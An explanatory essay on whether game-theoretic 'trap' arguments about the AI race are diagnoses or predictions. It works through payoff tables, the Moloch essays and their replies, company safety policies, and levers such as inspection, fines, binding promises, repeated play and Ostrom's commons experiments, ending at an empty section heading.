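# Diagnostic and predictive readings of coordination-failure arguments about AI

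## What is a coordination-failure argument about AI, and why is it called fatalistic?

A coordination-failure argument about AI is an argument that companies and states are in a race that none of them wants and none can quit on its own. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, gave a short version of it at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Both companies are trying to build machines that match people at every cognitive task. Hassabis thought such machines were perhaps five to ten years away, while Amodei thought one or two years more likely. Both men wanted more time. Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good for society, but that it "would require some coordination". Amodei said that he preferred Hassabis's timeline to his own. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, told Amodei that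 he could just slow down, he replied that he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow down was very hard to get. He thought that he and Hassabis could work something out if China were not in the race.

In the same week, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. He said, "I think so" (quoted in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

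The usual name for a situation like this is a multipolar trap: several competing parties each do what is best for themselves, and all end up worse off than if they had held back together. AI is only one example. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, illustrates the idea with scientists who compete for grants. Each spends more time on applications to get ahead of the others, until all have lost research time and the pot of money is no bigger. A scientist who opts out loses the job to one who doesn't, and if they all promised to cap their hours, each would have a reason to cheat. (Writers on AI often call the force behind such traps Moloch, a name that comes from Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*.)

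### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes this more exact. In a simple example, two AI companies, A and B, must each decide whether to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented, and each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second. A payoff includes everything the company cares about: profit, prestige, and its fear of catastrophe.

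| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. A should therefore race whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both race and get 1 each, though both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by pausing together.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting (here, racing) whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. The outcome, joint racing, is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by changing its choice alone. A company that switched to pausing would see its payoff drop from 1 to 0. Joint pausing is not an equilibrium, because either company could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by racing. In 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma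 as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the leading American AI companies in these terms.

Suppose the payoff for racing alone falls from 5 to 2 while the other payoffs stay the same, perhaps because a government penalises racing alone or because the company comes to doubt that it could control what it would win.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

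If B races, A should still race, since 1 beats 0. But if B pauses, A now does better to pause as well, since 3 beats 2. The game has two equilibria, one in which both pause and one in which both race, and both companies prefer the first. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can bring down a stag together or settle for a hare each. It is also called an assurance game or trust dilemma, and these names fit better because each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose A thinks B will pause with probability *p*. Pausing is then worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so pausing is better when *p* is above one half. In the original table, pausing is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 1 + 4*p*, so racing is better however likely A thinks B is to pause.

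So it matters which game the companies are in. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that it is a stag hunt, because a high enough chance of losing control of the winning system makes the race not worth winning. Katja Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish racer. Executives' public statements are limited evidence of which game it is. Hassabis's answer to Bloomberg, that he would pause if the rest did, is what someone in a stag hunt would say. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma has every reason to say it too, since it gains when its rivals believe it and stop.

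### The fatalism objection

Critics who call such arguments fatalistic may be making any of three charges: that the arguments imply certain defeat, that they lead people to stop trying, or that they excuse those who race. A reply to one charge may not answer the other two.

The charge about certainty follows directly from the original table, in which each party does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma and the parties follow their interests, they will race. A treaty would change the payoffs, but it's not obvious that this helps, because the parties who would have to write and police the treaty are the ones who gain by breaking it. Some writers draw the conclusion outright, and *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes two of them to dispute them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms-control equilibrium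 in the early phase of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) seemed extremely unstable. The commentator Hunter Ash wrote in 2026 that "there is no pause button". An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes states that keep racing even when catastrophe is probable, because they regard guaranteed defeat as worse, though it then discusses how they might escape.

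Ash's sentence fits the charge of fatalism exactly. Aschenbrenner's passage fits it less well because he speaks of slim odds, a forecast that leaves room for error. An older complaint is that the certainty comes from the assumptions. An early reply to Alexander on the blog Nintil called his essay too pessimistic and suggested that assuming players are 95% selfish, rather than wholly selfish, would be enough to change the conclusion.

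Even if the argument leaves room for escape, it may lead people to stop trying. A legislator who hears that no agreement can hold has less reason to draft one, and an engineer who might have worked on ways to verify a treaty has less reason to start. People can respond this way without being irrational or faint-hearted, because campaigning for a treaty is itself something like a stag hunt, in which the effort is worth making only if enough others make it too. A persuasive account of why everyone races makes each person think others are less likely to join the campaign, and once that likelihood falls below some threshold, staying out is the sensible choice. This claim can't be settled with a payoff table, because it is about how the argument affects its audience, and it could be true even if the argument is entirely sound.

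Amodei's remarks at Davos show how easily people conflate the charges. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, he says he is sceptical of "doomerism", which he explains as the view that we're doomed and there's nothing we can do, or that this is the most likely outcome. Those views are very different, because a person can think disaster is the most likely outcome and still think people can do a great deal about it.

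The charge about excuses is a moral one. If anyone in a company's position would race, nobody in that position seems to be to blame for racing. Grace, writing in TIME in 2023, pointed out that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people but a great deal to researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune, and that talk of an arms race strengthens the story that suits them. Politicians and lobbyists also use the story. Lawfare collects American examples, including the head of a technology trade group who defended a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as important in the race against China.

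The companies' own safety rules add support to the charge of fatalism. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the risks had changed and saying so publicly. Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to stop training a model that had outpaced the company's safety research. Semafor reported an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". That September, the heads of both companies called for a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. The White House science adviser replied that labs that believed their products were dangerous were free to stop, according to The Times of India's *Everyone in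 AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026).

"We can't stop alone" may be both true and convenient. One way to tell a reason from an excuse is to check whether the speaker has said under what conditions it would stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which attributes the change to "a collective action problem", gives some conditions. The company promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all close competitors can show their risks to be contained and its own precautions fall short of theirs. This resembles a stag hunter's offer to cooperate if the others do. But Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions hold, and it warns that it will often lack the information to tell.

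### The diagnostic reply

Defenders of trap arguments reply that calling the race a trap identifies what produces the bad outcome, and therefore what would have to change to avoid it: how much a side gains by racing alone, what each side can see of the other, and which promises each can make binding. Identifying these possible changes does not imply that nobody will make them.

This is the diagnostic reading of a trap argument. On the predictive reading, the same argument is a claim that the bad outcome will happen, or probably will. The diagnostic reading is possible because an equilibrium depends on conditions. "Both companies race" is the equilibrium of the original table given those payoffs, that information, and the companies' inability to make commitments. Lowering a single payoff from 5 to 2 added a second equilibrium. The information and the inability to make commitments matter just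 as much as the payoffs.

The table describes a single choice that each company makes without seeing the other's. With more information, a joint pause can hold. This requires that the choice recur every few months with no known last round, and that each company can see what the other did last time and will answer racing with racing from then on. A company that breaks the pause then gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, while one that keeps it gets 3 each time, so after three rounds the totals are 7 and 9. There must also always be at least a 50% chance of another round. Aschenbrenner's worry about superintelligence is in effect that there might not be one, because the first to reach it gains a decisive advantage. Commitment can also change the result. If each company could post a bond worth 3 and forfeit it by racing, racing would yield 2 against a rival that paused and −2 against one that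 raced. Pausing would yield 3 and 0, making it the better choice whatever the rival did.

So "both racing is the equilibrium" implies "both will race" only if we also assume that the payoffs, the information and the means of commitment will stay roughly as they are until it is too late. This assumption is a forecast about governments and institutions. It may well be right, but it needs evidence that game theory doesn't supply. Aschenbrenner seems to see this, since he turns from the incentives to ask how the climate treaties have gone.

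Forecasts about AI often come as a single number, p(doom), which is a person's overall probability that AI leads to catastrophe. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, both Amodei and Elon Musk have given figures of 10% or more. An overall probability covers both the futures in which governments reach an agreement and those in which they don't, so two people can agree on every cell of the payoff table and still report very different figures because one of them expects a treaty. The essay uses "p(doom)" more narrowly, for the chance that whoever wins the race loses control of the result. That is a risk *if built*, and it can be far from the overall probability. Someone who thinks that superintelligence built in a race would almost surely be fatal, but that governments will almost surely prevent the race, assigns a very high risk if built and a low overall p(doom).

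A person might think the race would be fatal, be able to name measures that would stop it, and still expect nobody to take them. It is harder to say whether that person can answer the charge of fatalism by saying that the argument is only a diagnosis.

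## Do the authors of these arguments diagnose, predict or both?

Whether trap arguments only diagnose depends partly on what their authors wrote. An author diagnoses by explaining why companies race and forecasts by saying they will keep racing. Many sentences are conditional forecasts, which give the likelihood of an outcome under a stated condition, such as the likelihood of catastrophe if governments reach no agreement. A conditional forecast fits the diagnostic reading as long as people could change the condition. If the author adds that they can't or won't, the forecast becomes almost unconditional.

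### *Meditations on Moloch*

The first half of Alexander's 2014 essay is nearly all diagnosis. He starts with an imaginary country where everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and must help kill anybody who breaks a rule, criticises one or fails to enforce one. Every citizen hates these rules, but they last because each citizen expects the others to enforce them. He then gives fourteen more examples, from arms races to the American Congress, and draws a general pattern from them. People are competing for one thing, and somebody gains an edge by sacrificing something else. Rivals must make the same sacrifice or drop out, and once everyone has made it, nobody is ahead and they have all lost what they gave up.

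Alexander then asks why life isn't far worse than this would suggest. He gives four restraints and later explains how he expects technology to weaken each one.

| Restraint | How it holds today | How technology weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Spare resources | People have more than they need to survive, so they can afford art and other luxuries | Digital minds that copy themselves quickly use up the surplus |
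| Physical limits | A slave owner who starves or exhausts his slaves gets less work out of them | Drugs and tracking devices get round the limits, and robots have no need of food or sleep |
| Competition to please people | A coffee plantation has to satisfy its customers and attract workers | Robots replace the workers, who then have no money to spend as customers |
| Coordination | Governments, schools, guilds and friends make rules and punish those who break them | Untraceable markets escape the rules, and a superintelligence overpowers anyone who might enforce them |

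Alexander counts coordination as the only restraint that gives a good reason for things not getting worse. By coordination he means an agreement plus some way of enforcing it, which need not involve a government (students who shun cheats have both). This is close to what defenders of trap arguments call a lever, a change that alters which action the parties find best. Alexander also compares institutions to rivers that follow the terrain of incentives, and says people can dig canals. But he adds that they dig only when they have an incentive to, "which is not always".

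The last column of the table is a forecast. Alexander writes that as technology advances, our power to coordinate "will not be nearly up to the task". He says all this will happen "absent an extraordinary effort". It could end either with a superintelligence that turns the universe into something worthless, such as paper clips, or with an economy of digital minds that compete away everything they value, perhaps even consciousness.

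But he then rules out most forms the effort could take. A country that banned dangerous technology at home would still face competitors that hadn't, and they would destroy it or force it to compete again. The only escape he sees is to put a single superintelligence that shares human values in charge of everything. He thinks this is possible because the first machine able to improve itself might get so far ahead that it could suppress all rivals permanently. He writes that we would be "super-doomed" if several machines were likely to reach that point together.

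So Alexander isn't telling anyone to give up, but his hope depends on somebody reaching superintelligence well ahead of everyone else. Monitoring, treaties and penalties all belong to the coordination that he expects to fail. Anyone who cites the essay today in support of a treaty is using its first half against its second. (He is warier of single powers on a human scale. A king stands outside the competition, he says, but you might get Stalin. Some readers replied that even a king has to compete, because he needs his generals and officials to stay loyal.)

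### The replies

Zvi Mowshowitz (2019), in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, traces Alexander's pessimism to an assumption that competitors must make any sacrifice that would strengthen them. This is roughly true under perfect competition, in which many sellers offer the same product, anyone can enter the market and everyone knows everything about it. Few real contests meet those conditions. Mowshowitz reviews Alexander's examples and finds that most turn out tolerably well. Poison doesn't keep getting into the coffee, most communities get most people to contribute, and most countries spend a reasonable share of their income on their armies, though he considers Congress hopeless. On this view, the traps are real but weaker than they would have to be for Alexander's forecast to hold. The AI race isn't perfect competition either, since only a few companies can afford to build the most capable systems.

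The early reply that proposed making players 95% selfish disputes the examples. In the country of electric shocks, somebody at a family dinner says the rules are mad. The relatives agree, and none of them wants to kill the speaker. They talk to friends they trust, who talk to others, until nobody enforces the rules. This works only if each speaker can be fairly sure the listener won't inform on them, which makes it a stag hunt.

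The same reply also addresses Alexander's fish farms. A thousand farms on a lake each earn $1,000 a month, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so when they all pollute nobody makes anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If everyone uses one, each farm makes $700. A farm that then switches its filter off makes $999, while the others drop to $699. Alexander concluded that a self-interested owner never has a reason to filter and would rather leave any pact to the others. The reply proposes a contract that takes effect only when every owner has signed, after which a court fines anyone who stops filtering. An owner deciding whether to sign is then choosing between $700 a month and nothing. The scheme needs a court that can enforce the fine. The lake has one, but rival states mostly don't. The reply also admits that a stubborn owner could demand payment for signing.

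The 95% figure matters less than the reply suggests. Suppose a company in the prisoner's dilemma table above gives weight *w* to its rival's payoff and 1 − *w* to its own. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 3 and racing is worth 5(1 − *w*), so pausing is better only when *w* is above 0.4. A company that is 95% selfish values racing at 4.75 and still races. A little concern for others has more effect when an action affects a great many people, though, because the small weights add up, and the table leaves out most of the people whom an AI catastrophe would harm.

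Both replies make an exception for superintelligence. Mowshowitz says that defying Moloch from day to day "won't cut it against an AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The early reply lists a bad superintelligence and an economy of digital minds among the problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. This is a large concession, but it applies once such machines exist. Until then, the racers are companies and governments run by people, so the replies' evidence about how people escape traps is still relevant to them.

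In *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner’s Dilemmas* (2025), the first in a series of posts on LessWrong, Jonah Wilberg argues that critics who point to all the cooperation in the world must also show that it doesn't come from temporary plenty. Alexander had already allowed for a pleasant interval while resources last. Wilberg also thinks that an ordinary prisoner's dilemma is a poor model of what Alexander's essay describes. In a single game nobody dies out and nothing gets steadily worse, whereas Alexander describes a process in which the less ruthless disappear.

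Wilberg's preferred model has a very large population whose members each either cooperate or defect. They meet at random, play a prisoner's dilemma, and reproduce in proportion to their payoffs. With the payoffs from the table above, let *x* be the share of the population that pauses. Pausing then earns 3*x* on average and racing earns 1 + 4*x*. Under the replicator equation, the standard rule for such models, a strategy's share grows when its payoff beats the population's average and shrinks when it falls short. For pausing, the rate of change comes to

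*x*(1 − *x*)(3*x* − (1 + 4*x*)) = −*x*(1 − *x*)(1 + *x*).

This is negative for every *x* between 0 and 1, so pausing dies out from any starting share below 1. If everyone pauses, nothing changes, but a single racer is enough to start the decline.

In this model Moloch is unbeatable in the sense that persuading more people to cooperate raises *x* only temporarily, and a treaty that changes the payoffs of one game leaves the others unchanged. Someone would have to change the payoffs across the whole population at once. The model also makes the argument more of a forecast than the original game did, because it describes which way *x* moves over time.

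But the result depends on the payoffs. With the stag hunt table's payoffs, the rate becomes *x*(1 − *x*)(2*x* − 1), and pausing spreads once more than half the population does it. The model also describes a vast population of strangers, while the AI race has a handful of parties who know each other. Wilberg agrees that the bad ending is avoidable in evolutionary models, for instance when players remember past games or the population has a spatial structure.

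Richard Ngo objects to naming the force at all in *Meditations on Mot*, an essay Wilberg discusses. Ngo blames another Canaanite god, Mot, for every disease we can't yet cure and every flying car we don't have. Nobody needs a god to explain missing technology, because technology is missing until someone invents it, and Ngo thinks the same is true of coordination. This is about as purely diagnostic as a reading of Moloch can get, since it identifies things to invent without predicting whether anyone will invent them. Wilberg replies that a steady decline in cooperation is as real a force as gravity, which also comes down to an equation for how things change over time.

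### What the writers on AI predict

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* predicts that an international treaty on AI safety would not hold, and calls the hope for one fanciful. Aschenbrenner identifies an incentive to break such a treaty, the decisive advantage of reaching superintelligence first, but he uses it as evidence for his forecast. The forecast is about a close race, however, and his remedy was for the United States to get far enough ahead to have time for safety work and to offer China a deal from a position of strength.

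The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents human extinction as certain if anyone builds superhuman AI, but it doesn't predict whether anyone will. Aschenbrenner does make a forecast about governments, and someone who accepted it along with the book's claim about the machine would have to expect extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to forbid building such an AI.

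The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (2026) is harder to classify. The magazine accuses AI companies of turning their warnings into advertising, and notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI. But it declines to call this hypocrisy because, it argues, even if the people building AI wanted to stop, "the system cannot allow it". Employees would leave for competitors, valuations would collapse, investors would sue, and China would carry on.

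Three of these reasons could have started a diagnosis. Employees can leave for a competitor only while some competitor is still racing. Investors have a better case against a company that stops alone than against one that obeys a law, and valuations would fall less unevenly if every company had to stop. The New Republic article doesn't develop these reasons into a diagnosis, and its sentence about China is unconditional. Anyone defending it as a diagnosis would have to work out what could be changed to stop the race. The article ends by rejecting resignation and recommending, after Voltaire's *Candide*, that we cultivate our garden, meaning that we look after the people and institutions near us. But it grants that this won't stop the race, so it keeps the forecast that would justify resignation.

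In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei comes closest to stating the diagnostic reading as a principle. He recalls people who thought of building AI as a roll of cosmic dice, with "some fixed, random probability of disaster", and says this view was fundamentally wrong because the size of the risk depends on what people do. For example, whether someone can use a system to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards, and whether a developer loses control of a model depends partly on how carefully it trained the model and how well it can see what is going on inside.

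He treats competition as changeable too. He accepts that commercial pressure drives a race to the bottom, but says it can also push companies towards responsible practices. When recruits join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the payoff table, a company without the practice now has a lower payoff because it loses staff. This is the account of an interested party, and it doesn't show that the effect is large enough to matter in a close race, but he is still claiming that people can change the incentives.

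In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" is a forecast about what companies and governments would be willing to do, and he says little to support it. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe development is possible, all of which concern whether a pause is desirable. The first is a good reason not to pause alone, but a much weaker objection to a verifiable pause that those states also observe. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. So Amodei comes close to assuming fixed odds on whether companies could stop, although he rejects fixed odds when he discusses how to build AI. The slower pace he proposes instead falls somewhere between these two subjects.

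The diagnostic defence is therefore accurate about Yudkowsky and Soares's title, Ngo, the first half of Alexander's essay and most of what Amodei says on risk. When applied to the rest of Alexander's essay, Aschenbrenner's view of treaties or The New Republic, it keeps the sentences about incentives and drops the predictions. The result may well be a better argument than the original, but critics who found a forecast of defeat in these texts, or something close to one, weren't misreading them.

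### The same forecast in favour of racing

People who want to race also rely on the forecast. Aschenbrenner doubted that a treaty could hold in a close race and concluded that America should be far ahead. The philosopher Nick Land, whom Alexander discusses at length, sees much the same forces as Alexander does and thinks that people should conform to them. Alexander finds this appalling and compares it to freeing a monster that will eat its followers along with everyone else. He and Land disagree much less about where the forces lead than about whether people should go along with them.

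In a prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so it doesn't need to forecast the rival's choice. In a stag hunt, racing is the better choice only if the rival is likely to race too, so the decision depends on the forecast. The New Republic printed the claim that "China will continue regardless" in an attack on the companies, but if the AI race is a stag hunt, that claim is the premise an American company needs to justify continuing.

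## Which levers does naming a trap identify, and do they work?

In the prisoner's dilemma table, each company has two reasons to race. The first is temptation, because if its rival pauses, a company gets 5 by racing and 3 by pausing, a gap of 2. The second is fear, because if its rival races, a company gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing, a gap of 1.

Levers differ in which of these gaps they close. Closing only the temptation gap gives a stag hunt, in which both companies may still race because neither trusts the other. Closing only the fear gap, perhaps by guaranteeing a payoff of 1.5 to a company that pauses alone, gives a game of chicken, in which each company wants to race while the other pauses. Both gaps must be closed for pausing to be the best choice whatever the rival does.

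### Monitoring and penalties

Suppose inspectors catch a racing company with probability *d* and fine it *F*. Racing is then worth 5 − *dF* on average against a rival that pauses and 1 − *dF* against one that races, while pausing is still worth 3 and 0 respectively. The fear gap closes once *dF* exceeds 1, and the temptation gap closes once it exceeds 2. Closing both gaps therefore takes a detection rate above 50% if the fine is 4, or above 20% if the fine is 10. Weaker enforcement, with *dF* between 1 and 2, turns the game into chicken, where each company does better by racing if its rival pauses and by pausing if its rival races.

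Inspectors can also wrongly fine a company that paused. If they do so with probability *q*, the condition becomes (*d* − *q*)*F* > 2. The political economist Elinor Ostrom gives a similar example in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Two herders share a meadow and earn 10 each if both limit their animals, or nothing if both overgraze. A herder who overgrazes alone earns 11 while the other loses 1. A government that fines overgrazers 2 and never errs solves the problem. But if it judges each herder correctly only 70% of the time, overgrazing beside a restrained neighbour is worth 11 − 1.4 = 9.6 and restraint is worth 10 − 0.6 = 9.4. Both herders then overgraze and end up with −1.4 each, which is worse than the 0 they would get with no government. The government has to be right more than 75% of the time. A fine of 4 in the AI table requires the same accuracy if inspectors are equally likely to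 err in either direction.

Monitoring without penalties does not change the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A moves first and B sees what A has done. B races either way, so A races too. In the stag hunt, B does best to copy A, so A pauses because pausing yields 3 and racing yields 1.

A wrong diagnosis can therefore lead governments to choose the wrong lever. If they mistake a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt, they may build an inspection system that reliably detects racing but doesn't stop it. They may also mistake a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma and spend years negotiating sanctions when inspecting each other's data centres would have been enough.

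### Promises and payments

A company can also tie its choice to its rival's. Suppose A makes a binding promise to pause if, and only if, B verifiably pauses. This rules out both the 5 B would get by racing while A pauses and the 0 it would get by pausing while A races. B now gets 3 if it pauses and 1 if it races, so it pauses.

The hard part is making the promise binding. Once B has paused, A would gain by breaking its word, so B needs to know that a court, the threat of losing a bond or something else will stop A. A also has to see what B is doing in time to respond.

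In Ostrom's version, the herders write a contract themselves and share the cost of enforcing it. Signing is worthwhile if each herder's share is below 10, the amount each gains when both show restraint instead of overgrazing. For the AI companies, that gain is 2. Either party can refuse to sign and be no worse off than before, whereas nobody can refuse a mistaken fine. Ostrom assumes an enforcer who never fails, but warns that a real one might promise to enforce the contract and then be unable to.

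Governments could change the payoffs directly. A subsidy for pausing has to exceed 2 per company, the same figure as the expected fine. If the subsidy works, the government has to pay it every round, whereas it rarely has to collect a fine that works.

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it does to others, and it works if the expected payment exceeds 2. It works badly for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose racing carries a 1% chance of doing 1,000 units of damage. Full liability would cost the company 10 on average, but if the company is worth only 10, it expects to pay 0.1. After a bad enough catastrophe, there may also be no working court to collect the payment.

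Sharing the benefits is cheaper for outsiders. If a company that races alone must give its rival *t* out of its 5, racing alone is worth 5 − *t* and pausing alone is worth *t*. Any *t* above 2 closes both gaps. But the winner would have to hand over the money when its rivals are least able to make it pay.

### Playing again

When the choice recurs, the threat of future racing can take the place of a fine. The earlier requirement of a 50% chance of another round comes from a general formula. Let *δ* be the weight a company gives the next round relative to the present one, which combines the chance that there will be a next round with how much the company cares about it. Pausing for ever is worth 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² and so on, or 3/(1 − *δ*). Breaking the pause is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Pausing is at least as good when

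*δ* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A larger prize raises this threshold. If racing alone is worth 101, *δ* must be at least 98/100. Slow detection also raises it. If the rival takes *k* rounds to notice, the racer collects 5 in each of those rounds, and the condition becomes *δ*ᵏ ≥ 0.5. With a delay of four rounds, *δ* must be at least 0.84.

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper on labour markets and AI governance, argues that repetition can't sustain cooperation in AI development because it would require patient players, an endless game and perfectly observable actions, and AI development has none of these. Given the arithmetic of delay, the third condition seems too strict, since late detection makes a pause harder to sustain but doesn't rule it out. Aschenbrenner's worry that one round might decide everything is a much more serious problem, because *δ* would then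 be zero and the threat of future punishment would be empty. Dasdan calls the analysis diagnostic rather than prescriptive, but doubts that the remedies are feasible.

### Ostrom's objection

Ostrom thought models of this kind were useful for explaining how rational people reach results that none of them wants. But in *Reflections on the Commons*, the first chapter of *Governing the Commons* (1990), she wrote that they become dangerous when people use them as metaphors and as a basis for policy. A theorist holds certain constraints fixed to analyse a game, and readers then assume that those constraints are fixed in the world unless an outside authority changes them. Many herders and fishers can change their own constraints, unlike the prisoners in the original dilemma, who can't change the district attorney's terms because they are in jail. Elsewhere in the book, Ostrom criticised the habit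 of presuming that every collective-action problem is a prisoner's dilemma.

Her first example is the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers had been fighting over the best spots. Members of a local cooperative spent more than a decade working out a system. Each September the fishers list the usable sites, spaced so that one boat's nets don't block fish from reaching the next boat, and draw lots for them. Each boat moves one site east every day until January, then one site west every day after that, so that everyone gets a turn at the good sites. Cheating is hard to hide because the fisher whose turn it is will already be at the good spot. The fishers have settled the few violations at the local coffeehouse.

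They did this without a government inspector, which is mildly encouraging for states, since no government stands over them either. But the scheme relies on the victim of a violation at Alanya being there to see it, while a rival government may not know that a secret AI training run is under way. Ostrom's book also covers failures as well as successes, and she concluded that people's ability to escape such dilemmas varies from case to case.

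### Covenants and swords

Thomas Hobbes held that covenants without the sword are only words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this in a laboratory by letting people use agreements alone, penalties alone, or both.

Ostrom (2005) describes the design, in which eight people sat at separate terminals for 20 to 30 rounds. In each round everyone had either 10 or 25 tokens to divide between a safe market, which paid 5 cents a token, and a shared pool. If the group put *X* tokens into the pool, the pool returned 23*X* − 0.25*X*² cents, which the investors split in proportion to what they had put in. The group earned the most when *X* was 36. Players who cared only about their own money should each have invested 8, for a total of 64. In the 10-token version this would have earned each of them 66 cents a round instead of 91.

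The table gives Ostrom's results for the 1992 experiments and for related ones she and her colleagues reported in a 1994 book. Each percentage is what a group earned beyond the safe market's return, as a share of the most it could have earned. On this measure, the self-interested equilibrium scores about 40%.

| Condition | Tokens each | Share of the best possible | Broken agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
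| No talking, no fines | 10 | 37% | – |
| No talking, no fines | 25 | −3% | – |
| Discussion before every round | 10 | Close to 100% | 5% |
| Discussion before every round | 25 | 62% | 13% |
| Fines only | 25 | 39%, with the gain lost once fees and fines are deducted | – |
| One discussion, then fines | 25 | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines | – |
| Group agreed its own plan and fines | 25 | 93% | 4% |
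| Group failed to agree on them | 25 | 56% | 42% |

(Ostrom's text gives 62% for repeated discussion with 25 tokens, while a table in the same chapter gives 73%.)

Standard theory predicts that none of these changes will matter. Talk is not binding, because the players choose privately afterwards. Fining someone cost the punisher between 5 and 20 cents and benefited the whole group, so a selfish player would leave it to the others. But players often fined each other, mostly for investing too much. A few fined low investors, apparently to retaliate against players they suspected of having fined them.

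Talk alone did far better than fines alone. This may be because many people dislike breaking promises. In the AI table, if breaking a promise feels worse than losing 2, the temptation gap closes and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, which players can solve by talking. The players' behaviour fits this explanation fairly well. They were indignant when the total exceeded what they had agreed, and those who cheated tended to return to the agreed level after being scolded.

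The theory of repeated play doesn't describe the communities Ostrom studied very well. Her *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1998) reports that they never answered a single violation with permanent defection. The Nobel committee noted, when it awarded Ostrom the 2009 prize, that repeated games account for some of the institutions she studied, but that people seem more willing to punish than selfish players would be.

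The 93% is weaker evidence than it looks, because only six groups could write their own rules, all of them had played before, and the four that agreed may have been more cooperative than the two that didn't. There is better evidence that fines work poorly on their own. A later experiment, *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that letting players punish one another didn't raise cooperation in a similar game, but informal agreements did.

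Other experiments that Ostrom describes are closer to the problems a treaty would face. Schmitt, Swope and Walker let six of the eight players talk and excluded the other two. When the two outsiders could invest whatever they liked, the six reached an agreement only 31% of the time and broke half of the agreements they made. The whole group earned 6% of the best possible surplus. The six could see only the total, so they could always blame the outsiders for a bad result, even when some of the six had cheated. When the experimenters limited two human outsiders to between 4 and 12 tokens each, groups earned 80% of the best possible surplus. Those groups were already doing better before anyone talked, so the limit doesn't explain the whole difference.

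Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis ran a version with villagers in rural Colombia, who decided how many months a year to spend gathering wood. Some groups could talk, while others faced an official limit, a penalty for exceeding it and a 1 in 16 chance per round that the experimenter would inspect any given person. The villagers under the limit harvested more than those who could talk. In the AI table, a detection rate of 1 in 16 would need a fine above 32, more than six times the prize. The researchers think the rule also did harm by crowding out people's concern for the group.

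Penalties worked better when inspectors kept part of the fine for each violation they reported. Casari and Plott based an experiment on this system, which villages in the Italian Alps had used for centuries. Without talking or fines, players earned 28% of the best possible return. With strong fines, and in a somewhat altered game, they earned 94%, or 77% after subtracting the cost of inspections.

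All this is good evidence against the claim that people in a trap can escape only if an outsider forces them to. It is much weaker evidence about rival states. The players were betting small sums, and anyone who lost a round could try again in the next. The experimenters announced the exact total after every round and enforced every fine. Rival governments would have to gather that information themselves while their opponents tried to hide it, and they would have no experimenter to enforce the fines.

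Talk may also work for reasons that don't carry over to states. Janssen, Lee and Tyson list several explanations, including group identity, shared norms and the chance to judge whether the others are cooperative. Rocco and Warglien found that discussion by computer helped less than discussion face to face. Diplomats do meet face to face, but they carry out decisions that others make, and the next government may not feel bound by its predecessor's promises. We can't learn from experiments with students whether a government would keep its word when it thought its survival depended on breaking it.

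### A draft treaty

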